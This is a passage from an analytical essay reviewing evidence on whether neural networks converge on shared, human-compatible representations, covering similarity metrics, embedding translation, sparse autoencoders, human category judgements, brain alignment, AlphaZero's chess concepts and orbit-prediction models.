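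Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. In a study by Koepke and colleagues, discussed by Shi and colleagues, it collapsed on larger sets. Among 1,000 pictures, the ten nearest to a spaniel may be other dogs, but among a million they may all be spaniels on grass, and models that agree on the nearest pictures in the first case may disagree in the second. Koepke and colleagues inferred that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the finer comparison, and in some of their tests overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. The two interpretations are similar, because if models agree on the nearest 1% of inputs but less on the nearest 0.001%, they share something like "dog" more reliably than finer distinctions.

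In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues argue that the contrast between local and global is misleading. Neighbour overlap depends on which inputs are grouped together, whereas CKA also depends on how far apart they are. To compare global relations without comparing distances, they use the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the least total length. After calibration, more capable models shared more of these links, as well as more neighbours.

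The tree reflects less global structure than it appears to, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The number of other shared links was higher than expected by chance but showed no established trend with size.

You et al. also tested distances by giving less weight to a shared link when the models disagreed about its length. As the test grew stricter, agreement weakened and the trend with capability flattened. Even their moderate setting is severe. A link gets only 37% of its full weight if its two lengths, after adjustment for scale, differ by 1%, and almost none if they differ by 10%. The result rules out near-exact agreement on distances but not rough agreement.

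### Untrained models that agree

Null calibration detects agreement above chance, but some of that agreement does not come from learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to untrained versions of the same models with random weights. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones.

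The CKA comparison alone would not be convincing, because random weights may spread activity over more dimensions, which would raise the chance level of CKA. But untrained models also had more neighbour overlap. They shared 59% of each problem's five nearest neighbours, while trained models shared 44% and chance is about 0.6%. A network with random weights still tends to turn similar inputs into similar activity, so two such networks will both put problems with the same wording or format close together. Shuffling the problems would destroy this agreement, so it would still count as real after null calibration.

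Usama and Chang conclude that models' representations start out similar and diverge during training. Raw similarity between language models given the same text is therefore poor evidence that they have learned the same things. This is much less of a problem when comparing images with captions. An image and its caption share no pixels or words, so the representations of an untrained vision model and an untrained language model should have little similarity.

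The same study found that models agreed more on hard problems than on easy ones, which does not fit well with the Platonic hypothesis. If models agree because they are approaching the truth, they should agree most on problems they can solve. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. These figures come from only about 200 problems each and are not corrected for width, but neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that this is because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic and many ways to reason about everyday life, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it.

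They also report that similarity falls from 0.875 before the point where a simple classifier can first tell whether the model will answer correctly to 0.274 after it. Models may therefore be more alike in how they encode a question than in how they answer it. The size of the drop is doubtful, because the paper gives a score of 0.917 for deep layers in another analysis and does not explain the discrepancy.

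### Translating between models without paired examples

A working translation between two models is better evidence than a similarity score, because it has to get individual inputs right. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built one for text embeddings in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models' lists are incompatible, and the usual way to translate between them is to run the same passages through both models and learn how one model's lists correspond to the other's.

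Their method, vec2vec, does not need such pairs. It takes a million embeddings from each model, made from different passages, and learns a mapping that meets three main requirements. A second network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, translating an embedding there and back should return the original, and translation should preserve the similarities between passages. None of these requirements specifies which embeddings correspond, so the method can succeed only if the two collections have the same irregular shape.

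Jha and colleagues tested their translation method on new passages, in batches of 8,192. They translated each passage's embedding from one model to another and checked whether the nearest embedding produced by the second model belonged to the same passage. Between models built on different base networks, it did for 82% to 100% of passages, while untranslated embeddings did no better than chance. Three of the models were built on the same base network, BERT, and their embeddings matched for at least 99% of passages without translation. The shared base network explains that agreement, so only the other pairs are informative about convergence.

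The method worked best on text like its training data, which consisted of search queries and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, the match rate between models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. Even 1% is far above chance, which is about 0.01%, but many pairs translated poorly. With CLIP, an embedding model trained partly on images, the match rate ranged from almost nothing to 72%. Training was also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

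To test whether translation preserved meaning, Jha and colleagues checked whether a correct disease description was among the ten closest to each translated medical record. It was for 9% to 36% of records when the models had different base networks, compared with 76% to 100% when the same model represented both the records and the descriptions. Some of the diseases never appeared in the translator's training data, which the researchers take as evidence of a universal representation. The low rates suggest a more modest conclusion, that translation preserves much of the structure but also loses much of it.

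For the natural abstraction hypothesis, vec2vec matters mainly because it shows that an ordinary network can learn a translation between these models' representations. This answers the earlier worry that a translation might exist but be infeasible to compute. But all of these models learned to represent human text for similar purposes, and Jha and colleagues restrict their version of the Platonic hypothesis to networks with the same objective and the same kind of data.

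### Agreement on single features

A translator converts a whole representation at once, without identifying individual concepts such as "tree" or "person". To find individual concepts, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which look for features that are only occasionally active. A natural test of convergence would be to extract features from two models and see whether they match.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran what amounts to the control for that test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data and changed only the random seed. For one part of Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, the autoencoders had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them. Features differed between seeds in three language models and with several autoencoder designs. An older design was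 more consistent than TopK, then the state of the art.

Each comparison used only one language model, so the disagreement came from the tool. A failure to match features between two models therefore doesn't show that the models have different concepts. The result also makes it harder to infer from a human-looking feature that the network uses the corresponding concept, since another run of the tool might have divided the same activity differently. Paulo and Belrose regard the features as a useful way to break up a model's activity, but warn against treating them as a complete and universal list.

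Sparse features may still help to explain why models agree on neighbours. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose that every object has a few attributes and that a model represents the object as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute. Two models might both represent a spaniel as furry, brown and four-legged but give colour different weights. Objects that share most of their attributes would be close together in both models, while larger distances would depend on the weights. Gröger and colleagues found this pattern.

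In support, they extracted sparse features from a range of models and found that similarity based on these features often agreed better across models than similarity based on the original activity. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's result, because two sets of features can divide up the attributes differently and still group the same objects together. They also found that language and embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones, as one would expect if part of the disagreement is error from limited data. If so, more training should reduce the disagreement, though not the part that comes from different weights.

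Huh and colleagues cite some evidence that individual neurons match across vision models. These "Rosetta neurons" respond to the same visual patterns in different models. Such a match is closer to a shared concept than a similar table of distances is, but the evidence does not show how much of each network the matching neurons account for.

### Why agreement among models is not agreement with people

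When models share data and architecture, their agreement mainly shows that training is repeatable. Networks organise their inputs in similar ways despite different random starting points and modest changes in design, which counts against the view that their concepts are arbitrary. This is a much weaker result than convergence among a wide variety of minds, because the similarity could come from anything the models have in common, such as their training text, their architecture, or the habits of the people who build them.

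Agreement between vision and language models is the best of this evidence, because the models receive different inputs and their neighbour overlap remains after correction. However, the choices people made in taking the photographs and writing the captions could still explain the agreement.

Most of these studies compare models only with each other, so they can't test human-compatibility. Models that all treated a stand of aspen as a single thing could still have perfect neighbour overlap. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that agreement also doesn't settle what the models' representations are about. They use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light, correlation alone can't determine whether it represents "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". Two models could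 both group the badly lit horse with the dogs and agree completely. Landau and Keren think that to determine what the state represents, researchers would have to examine how a system uses it and when that use succeeds or fails.

Huh and colleagues make one direct comparison with human perception. They arranged colours by how often colour words occur near each other in text, and again by how often the colours occur near each other in images. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour differences. This is a real match with people on a concept that varies continuously, but both the text and the images already reflect human colour vision, because people wrote the text and engineers design cameras to match what people see.

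The researchers also point out that the AI community often tries to build systems that reason and perform as people do. Developers keep the designs that do well on human tasks and abandon the rest, so models may resemble one another partly because people selected them for the same abilities. Learners that represent the world differently could perform well on tasks that nobody has tested.

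## Whether models sort ordinary things as people do

Researchers have to compare models with people to test the sub-claim of human-compatibility, and the result depends on what they compare. A model may agree with people that chairs, tables and sofas are furniture but disagree about whether a rug is. It may also agree about every familiar object but sort an unfamiliar one differently. A high overall score can hide both kinds of disagreement. If 50 of the 1,000 objects in a test are borderline, a model that agrees with people about all the clear cases and guesses yes or no at random on the rest will still agree with them about 97.5% of the time.

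### Choosing the odd one out

Psychologists often show people three objects and ask which is least like the other two. The answer depends on which properties someone considers important. Given a fire engine, a tomato and a bicycle, a person who goes by colour will pick the bicycle, and a person who groups the vehicles together will pick the tomato.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) put 4.7 million of these questions to both ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The questions covered 1,854 everyday objects, and more than 12,000 people had already answered them. From each set of answers, the researchers derived 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related", and scored every object on each dimension so that the scores would predict the choices.

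Thirty-one of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's 66 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. These matches may be loose, because at a correlation of 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. Agreement on broad categories was clearer. When the researchers used the scores to sort objects into 18 categories, they got 83% right with ChatGPT's scores, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with people's, compared with about 10% by chance.

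The models tended to make finer distinctions of kind, with separate dimensions for categories such as vegetables and headwear. People relied more on appearance, and their choices produced dimensions for red, white and black that neither model had. ChatGPT read short descriptions while people saw photographs, which could explain its lack of colour dimensions, but Gemini saw photographs and lacked them too. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* also found that people's similarity judgements converge across words and pictures, so the difference between the two may matter less than expected.

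A model can lack a colour dimension in this task and still have concepts of colour. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models to judge how similar pairs of colours, sounds and other sensory stimuli were. The models' answers correlated with people's in all six datasets and reproduced the colour wheel. ChatGPT may therefore have represented how colours relate to one another but given colour little weight when it compared objects.

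Models agree with people less when the names of objects don't help. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* used 32 objects with the same shape but different materials. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, made the same choice as people for 47% of the sets of three objects, compared with 33% expected by chance. But the model and the 18 human participants agreed on the most obvious division, which separated six objects from the rest.

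### Broad categories in vision models

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of question to find which distinctions vision models miss. They recorded 473 people's choices on three types of photograph set, then trained the models on human-like judgements and tested them again. Random guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time.

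| Photographs in each set | Agreement before training | Agreement after training | One person's agreement with the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three from different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three from the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category and one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Muttenthaler and colleagues emphasise the first row, arguing that vision models capture similarities between closely related things, such as breeds of dog, but not the broad categories that connect a dog to a fish. One image classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. But DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, was further below the human figure on distinctions within a category (about eight percentage points) than on broad categories (about five). Two language models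 that also take images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better.

To correct the problem, the researchers adjusted SigLIP, a network that had learned from images and their captions. They replaced each number in its representation with a weighted sum of the existing numbers, choosing the weights to match human choices about the 1,854 objects. This raised its agreement with people on those objects from 44% to 62%. They considered about 67% the highest possible score. They then used the adjusted network to label ten million sets of photographs and trained other models to copy it. Afterward, the classifier represented lizards as more like other animals.

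The success of such a simple adjustment suggests that SigLIP already had most of the information it needed to group things as people do, in a form that was easy to extract. It gave the wrong weight to some properties, like the mind in the gear example that gave speed far more weight than temperature. Such a mismatch is weak evidence that a model has alien concepts. But the researchers needed human judgements to find the right weights, so ordinary training had not produced the human arrangement. SigLIP's captions also came from people, so its success doesn't show that a model would learn these categories from the world alone.

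### Typical members and disputed ones

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments and compared people's judgements with how more than 40 language models represent the same words.

The researchers first grouped each model's representations into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a small model by current standards, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give every word a fixed list of numbers based on the words around it, also did about as well as recent language models. A learner can therefore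 recover much of the human grouping just from which words appear near each other in human writing, so agreement with human categories is a poor test of whether the physical world favours those groups.

Agreement about typicality was much weaker. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and reached 0.38 for BERT. The layers that best separated the categories matched the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

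These figures describe distances inside the models, which may differ from the answers the models would give. Du and colleagues compared the two methods for Qwen2-VL, which takes both images and text. Similarities based on its odd-one-out choices correlated at 0.70 with people's, while those based on its internal image features correlated at 0.42. The features came from the visual part of the model alone, which may explain some of the gap. For Llama 3.1, a text-only model, the two methods gave almost the same result, 0.51 and 0.49. Shani and colleagues may therefore have underestimated how closely some models match people on typicality, though probably not all.

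They also conclude that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do but lose nuance. This is less convincing because their efficiency score favors groups whose members lie close together in a model's representation, and the clustering method is designed to find such groups. The comparison is therefore biased against human categories, even when the model has human concepts.

Neither study directly measures agreement about disputed cases. Shani and colleagues describe their clusters as matching human category boundaries, but their score measures which items are grouped together, without separating clear cases from doubtful ones, such as whether a sticking plaster is clothing. The last row of the table above has a similar limitation. People usually find it easy to pick out the odd photograph when the other two show the same category, and some of the best-scoring models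 had learned from the labels that defined those categories.

Hesitation is a better clue to where a boundary lies, because a learner with human concepts should hesitate where people do. People generally take longer over difficult choices, so Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each model's uncertainty with people's response times. Before the models were trained on human-like judgements, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 for broad categories, and between 0.21 and 0.43 when two of the photographs came from the same category. So the models were often confident where people hesitated. The training raised the correlation for broad categories to about 0.5. But it used estimates of human uncertainty as well as people's choices, so the improvement shows that models can learn where people hesitate, not that they would learn this without being taught.

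### Ratings of words

A model may also match people on some aspects of a concept and not others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. Seven of the scales covered aspects such as emotion and how easy a thing is to imagine, six covered the senses, and five covered movements, such as how much people experience a flower through actions of the torso.

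For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. All six of those sensory and movement results came from GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text. Xu and colleagues found that such models matched people better on visual properties. But Gemini was also trained on images, so that training can't fully explain GPT-4's results.

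The instructions make high scores hard to interpret. In their example prompt, the researchers ask the model how emotionally arousing "human beings think each word is". A model can answer correctly by predicting what people would say, without sharing their judgments. Failures are more informative, because they show that these models had not learned enough from human writing even to predict the ratings.

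### Larger models and the brain

Some researchers compare models with brain activity instead of people's answers. Typically, they scan people who are reading or listening to a text, give a model the same text, and look for weighted sums of the model's activity that predict the activity in each part of the brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 scanning studies from 2023 to 2025, partly to find out whether larger and more capable models match the brain better. The Platonic representation hypothesis implies that they should, provided that brains also approach an accurate model of the world.

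The review concludes that the match tends to improve with model size and performance. In one of the studies, Antonello and colleagues found that predictions of brain activity improved with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size produced roughly the same gain. Two other studies also found that larger models did better.

A wider model gives researchers more numbers to combine when predicting brain activity, which can improve the prediction even if the model has learned nothing extra. Lin and colleagues allowed for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, and the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Further improvements in predicting text did not improve the match.

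These findings make the review's conclusion look too favourable to the Platonic hypothesis. Language models seem to share something with the brain that width alone can't explain, since other studies found that specific linguistic properties contribute to the match. But it is much less clear that this similarity keeps increasing as models improve.

Fitting weights can also hide differences in how a model and a brain arrange the same information. Du and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT's dimensions accounted for brain activity in people looking at pictures. ChatGPT's dimensions did about 60% as well as dimensions from human judgements when the researchers compared tables of similarities, but 90% as well when they fitted weights for each small region of the brain.

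### Mistakes on unusual images

If people and models both use concepts that summarise the structure of the world, they should tend to misclassify the same inputs. Early results on image networks seemed to count against this prediction. In 2013, researchers found that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. In a well-known 2014 example, a network correctly identified a panda, then classified it as a gibbon after researchers added a faint pattern to the image.

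Some of these patterns help to predict what a picture shows, even though people don't perceive them. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered images to make a network misclassify them, labelled the images with the network's wrong answers, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified unaltered images far better than chance, so it had learned useful patterns that people don't see. This is fairly strong evidence that a successful learner can use features that humans don't use.

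A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that sorting photographs into a fixed list of categories is too narrow a task. A network can use any pattern that helps with those photographs, whereas a natural abstraction should help answer many different questions. The reply is reasonable, but it also means that the old networks' success at recognising ordinary objects was weak evidence for the hypothesis.

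Networks also misclassify some unaltered photographs that people find easier. Certain mistakes are understandable, such as taking a dark, shiny stone for a sea lion. Researchers testing whether a model's mistakes are human-like in general need to allow for coincidence. Suppose a person and a model each classify 80% of a set of images correctly. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, so they will succeed or fail together 68% of the time. Only agreement above that level suggests they find the same images difficult. When both are wrong, it also matters whether they give the same wrong answer.

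Muttenthaler and colleagues found that training on human-like judgements improved the accuracy of every model they tested on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, by up to 9.5 percentage points. This supports the idea that human categories capture something useful about the world, since they helped with a task the training was not designed for. Some of the benefit may have come from copying SigLIP, which had learned from more varied data than some of the other models. The result also measures only accuracy, and a model can make fewer mistakes without the remaining ones becoming more like people's.

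A separate comparison in the same study comes closer to testing human-likeness. It used cases where a model trained on human-like judgements disagreed with a similar model trained without them. Every participant sided with the first model more often than with the second. The second model relied more on superficial features of style.

Some failures reveal little about concepts. *Vision Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 47.6% on a test of spotting items that stand out by colour, brightness or orientation, which people notice without effort. But someone can understand "red" and still overlook a red object, so the low score may reflect how the model processes images. Much more capable models have also appeared since GPT-4o.

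### Familiar objects in new roles

Someone who needs to draw a circle and has no compass can trace around the base of a teapot. A ruler is more like a compass, since both are drawing instruments, but it is less useful here. To choose the teapot, a person has to recognize from its shape that it would work, even if they have never heard of anyone using it this way.

*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* found that language models were almost as good as people at identifying which objects go together, but worse at choosing an unusual tool for a task. GPT-4 scored 83% on grouping objects and 76% on choosing tools, and the weaker GPT-3.5 scored 73% and 59%. The result shows that a model can group objects as people do and still be worse at judging what they can be used for, though these are early models and the gap may have narrowed since.

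The difference matters for natural abstractions because a concept such as "teapot" is supposed to help with questions people didn't have in mind when they learned it. Most comparisons with people involve familiar objects and questions that human writing helps to answer. A harder test would use newly invented objects that no text describes. Researchers would first check that people agree on how to sort them, since otherwise there would be no human concept for a model to match.

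## What systems learn without human text

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess from the rules and games against itself, without training on human games or writing about chess. If it has the concepts that human players use, they can't have come from human writing.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's neural network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. A separate search uses these outputs to look ahead. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network alone. They took many from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose scoring rules people wrote by hand, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they fitted a weighted sum of a layer's activity to predict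 it, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested the predictions on new positions. As controls, they tried to predict random numbers from the network and to predict the concepts from the raw board.

Many concepts, including whether the opponent threatens checkmate, were easier to read from the network than from the board. After ten layers, a weighted sum of the network's activations accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

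Other concepts, several of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to find in AlphaZero's network. The method may be partly responsible, because it favoured sums that use few neurons, which made concepts spread across the chessboard harder to detect. Some errors reflected a real difference between the programs. In the 12 positions where the network-based estimate most overrated White compared with Stockfish's evaluation, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, while AlphaZero's network has to predict some of them itself.

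McGrath and colleagues warn that this method can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it, or show that the network uses the concepts they found. Even so, the result is better evidence for human-compatibility than finding "tree" in a language model, because AlphaZero learned without human text. But people invented chess, its rules already define pieces, captures and check, and AlphaZero has the same goal as a human player. The result therefore shows that learners who need answers to the same questions can arrive at similar concepts, but it gives little evidence about learners with different goals, or about whether those concepts summarise information at a distance.

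### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for such concepts by comparing the lines of play AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected. A candidate concept was a direction in the network's activity that used as few neurons as possible and scored higher for the chosen line than for the rejected one at every step.

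They then filtered the candidates with two tests. First, they kept only concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the relevant moves, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they kept only concepts whose direction could be reconstructed more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

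Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on some of the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards, with the last player solving only one more than before. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so practice or an easier second set of puzzles could explain some of the improvement.

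In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats to the square the grandmaster would have chosen immediately. This seemingly wasteful detour provokes a pawn move that weakens the black king's defences, which in one line makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White. The grandmaster missed the idea but called it clever after seeing the analysis. The same player found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles for this concept and two in the next four. Players did not seem to learn a different concept, which involved giving up material for space. One player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a puzzle afterwards.

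These results count against the strict claim that capable learners use only the concepts people already use. They fit the weaker claim that people could learn to use unfamiliar concepts, which is what Wentworth meant when he compared unfamiliar AI concepts to snow. Much of what the grandmasters learned consisted of new combinations of familiar ideas. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it treats a concept as relevant, for example by giving more weight to space and less to early king safety.

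The researchers deliberately selected concepts that were teachable. Many of the 97.6% they discarded were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so that figure doesn't measure how many concepts are alien. But nobody checked whether any of the discarded concepts were useful ones that no person could learn.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The laws that govern planets, unlike the rules of chess, are not a human invention. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the usual design for language models, to predict planets' positions in ten million simulated sequences. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

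To find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers trained it briefly on related tasks and observed how it generalised. They gave it 1% of the true gravitational forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for formulas that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples, and three of them left out distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

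The test was a little unfair, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, which is hard to infer from its orbit. A light planet and a much heavier one that start at the same place with the same velocity follow almost the same path around a star. This could explain some of the failure, but it doesn't obviously explain why distance would drop out.

The same study included Othello, a board game in which players place pieces and flip their opponent's. When networks trained to predict moves had to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. They had apparently kept little more than they needed to predict moves. This fits Millidge's definition of an abstraction as a summary that answers a given set of queries. If next-move prediction is the only query, the summary may not need to include the whole board.

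A network's design also affects whether it needs a summary. A transformer can reread the whole sequence at every step, while a recurrent network has to carry a summary forward. In a simpler task, tracking a position on a short line, the transformer did worse than recurrent networks and similar designs. We would expect this from Wentworth's argument about limited capacity, although the transformer had no such disadvantage in Othello.

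In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the orbit result to how Vafa and colleagues represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network an unrelated symbol for each, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds in its representation. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as numbers and added noise to past positions during training to make the network more robust to its own errors.

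The new networks learned different things depending on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, a weighted sum of the network's activity gave the orbit's shape and orientation almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the force less accurately (about 0.9). With two positions, it gave the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the orbit's shape less accurately (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, after the astronomer who found that orbits are ellipses, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions.

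Both networks have all the information about the force. Liu and colleagues simulated a single planet around a star of fixed mass, so the force per unit of the planet's mass depends only on the planet's position, which is part of the input. The networks differ only in how easy the force is to read off. Changing the context length was therefore enough to determine which concept got a simple embedding, and the theorems about natural latents don't address that.

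The ellipse is also a good candidate for the natural abstraction here. It satisfies redundancy because it stays the same throughout an orbit and can be worked out from a short stretch of the path, whereas the force changes as the planet moves. Physicists prefer forces because they also explain falling apples, tides and rockets, but these networks were trained only on orbits. Their failure to find Newton's law is therefore weak evidence against natural abstractions, and stronger evidence that near-perfect prediction on one task does not produce the concept that people find most useful across many tasks.

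### Models of matter and of actions

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models that take very different inputs, including atomic positions, written chemical formulas and protein sequences. A few were ordinary language models, but most had learned from scientific data. The better a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representations of materials resembled those of the best model. The researchers mainly compared which inputs each model represented as neighbours, a measure that holds up fairly well to the calibration described earlier.

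The estimated number of dimensions each model used to represent a set of structures was about five for small molecules and about ten for a more varied set of materials, with fairly little difference between models. A molecule with ten atoms has 30 coordinates, so these low numbers are evidence for abstractability. The evidence is modest because the small molecules were all close to their most stable shapes, which removes much of the variation in advance.

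The main reason for caution is that models can agree even when they do badly on unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers gave larger molecules to models trained mostly on materials, nearly all the models did badly, yet their representations contained almost the same information because they had all missed the same things. The language models similarly agreed more on hard problems than on easy ones. Agreement is therefore evidence of a shared picture of the world only if the models are also right.

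One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented the molecules quite differently from the other strong models. It did worse on a broader test, so Wentworth could reasonably class it as a narrow system that doesn't need to converge. On familiar inputs, models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than models with the same design but different data, which suggests that much of the convergence comes from shared datasets. The study didn't test whether the models' concepts are human-compatible, because it didn't compare them with chemists' concepts.

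Most of these models predict properties of a fixed structure. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict how a simulated scene will look after an action, such as pushing a block or pulling a rope. The networks all used the same type of predictor, but each received its images through a different existing vision network. If predicting the effects of actions favours one representation, the predictors should grow more alike even though their inputs differ.

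The predictors that used SigLIP or MAE, which are transformers like DINOv2, became more like the reference predictor, which used DINOv2. Agreement usually fell when the images first went through a barely trained predictor, then often rose again with training, so the similarity didn't come only from the vision networks. But the predictor that used ResNet, an older design, stayed far from the rest. Poor performance doesn't fully explain this, because the ResNet predictor succeeded 76% of the time in a maze task, slightly more often than the predictors that used larger versions of DINOv2.

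Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters to connect them. In the maze, these hybrids succeeded in 72–90% of attempts. In a harder task with a wall, they succeeded in 42–64% when the first half came from the DINOv2 or SigLIP predictor, but in at most 2% when it came from the MAE predictor. The researchers attribute the low rate to MAE's weaker performance in that task, though the MAE predictor succeeded more than half the time on its own.

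These experiments use much less human text than language models do, but they still use some, since SigLIP learned from captions. All the predictors also share one design. The results support convergence among similar learners with the same task, and the ResNet case suggests that even a different way of processing images can prevent convergence.

### Two ways to add, or one

Researchers can disagree about whether two networks have converged even when they know almost exactly what each one computes. A well-studied example is *modular addition*, in which numbers start again after reaching a fixed limit. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 9 + 7 = 4.

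Networks trained on such sums place the numbers around a circle. In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the angles. Nine o'clock is at 270° and seven o'clock at 210°, which together make 480°, or one full turn plus 120°, and 120° is four o'clock. In coordinates, adding angles requires multiplication:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a different method, the "pizza" algorithm, in which the network averages the two points. The average of nine and seven lies inside the circle, toward eight o'clock. The average of one and three, which also add up to four, lies toward two o'clock. Eight and two are at opposite ends of the same line, so the network only needs to work out which line the average is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easier for an ordinary network to compute than products.

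The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 5 and 11, because their average is the centre of the circle. With an odd limit such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and networks also combine several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. The network's design can determine which algorithm it learns, and a single network can contain both. This seems to count against convergence in a tiny task where each question has only one right answer.

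*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of one algorithm. The argument starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one replace a sum with several smaller ones. For example, to add 9 and 7 on a 12-hour clock, one can add their remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Division by 3 leaves 0 and 1, which add to 1. Division by 4 leaves 1 and 3, which add to 4, and this counts as 0 because 4 is divisible by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainders of 1 and 0 is 4, so the answer is 4.

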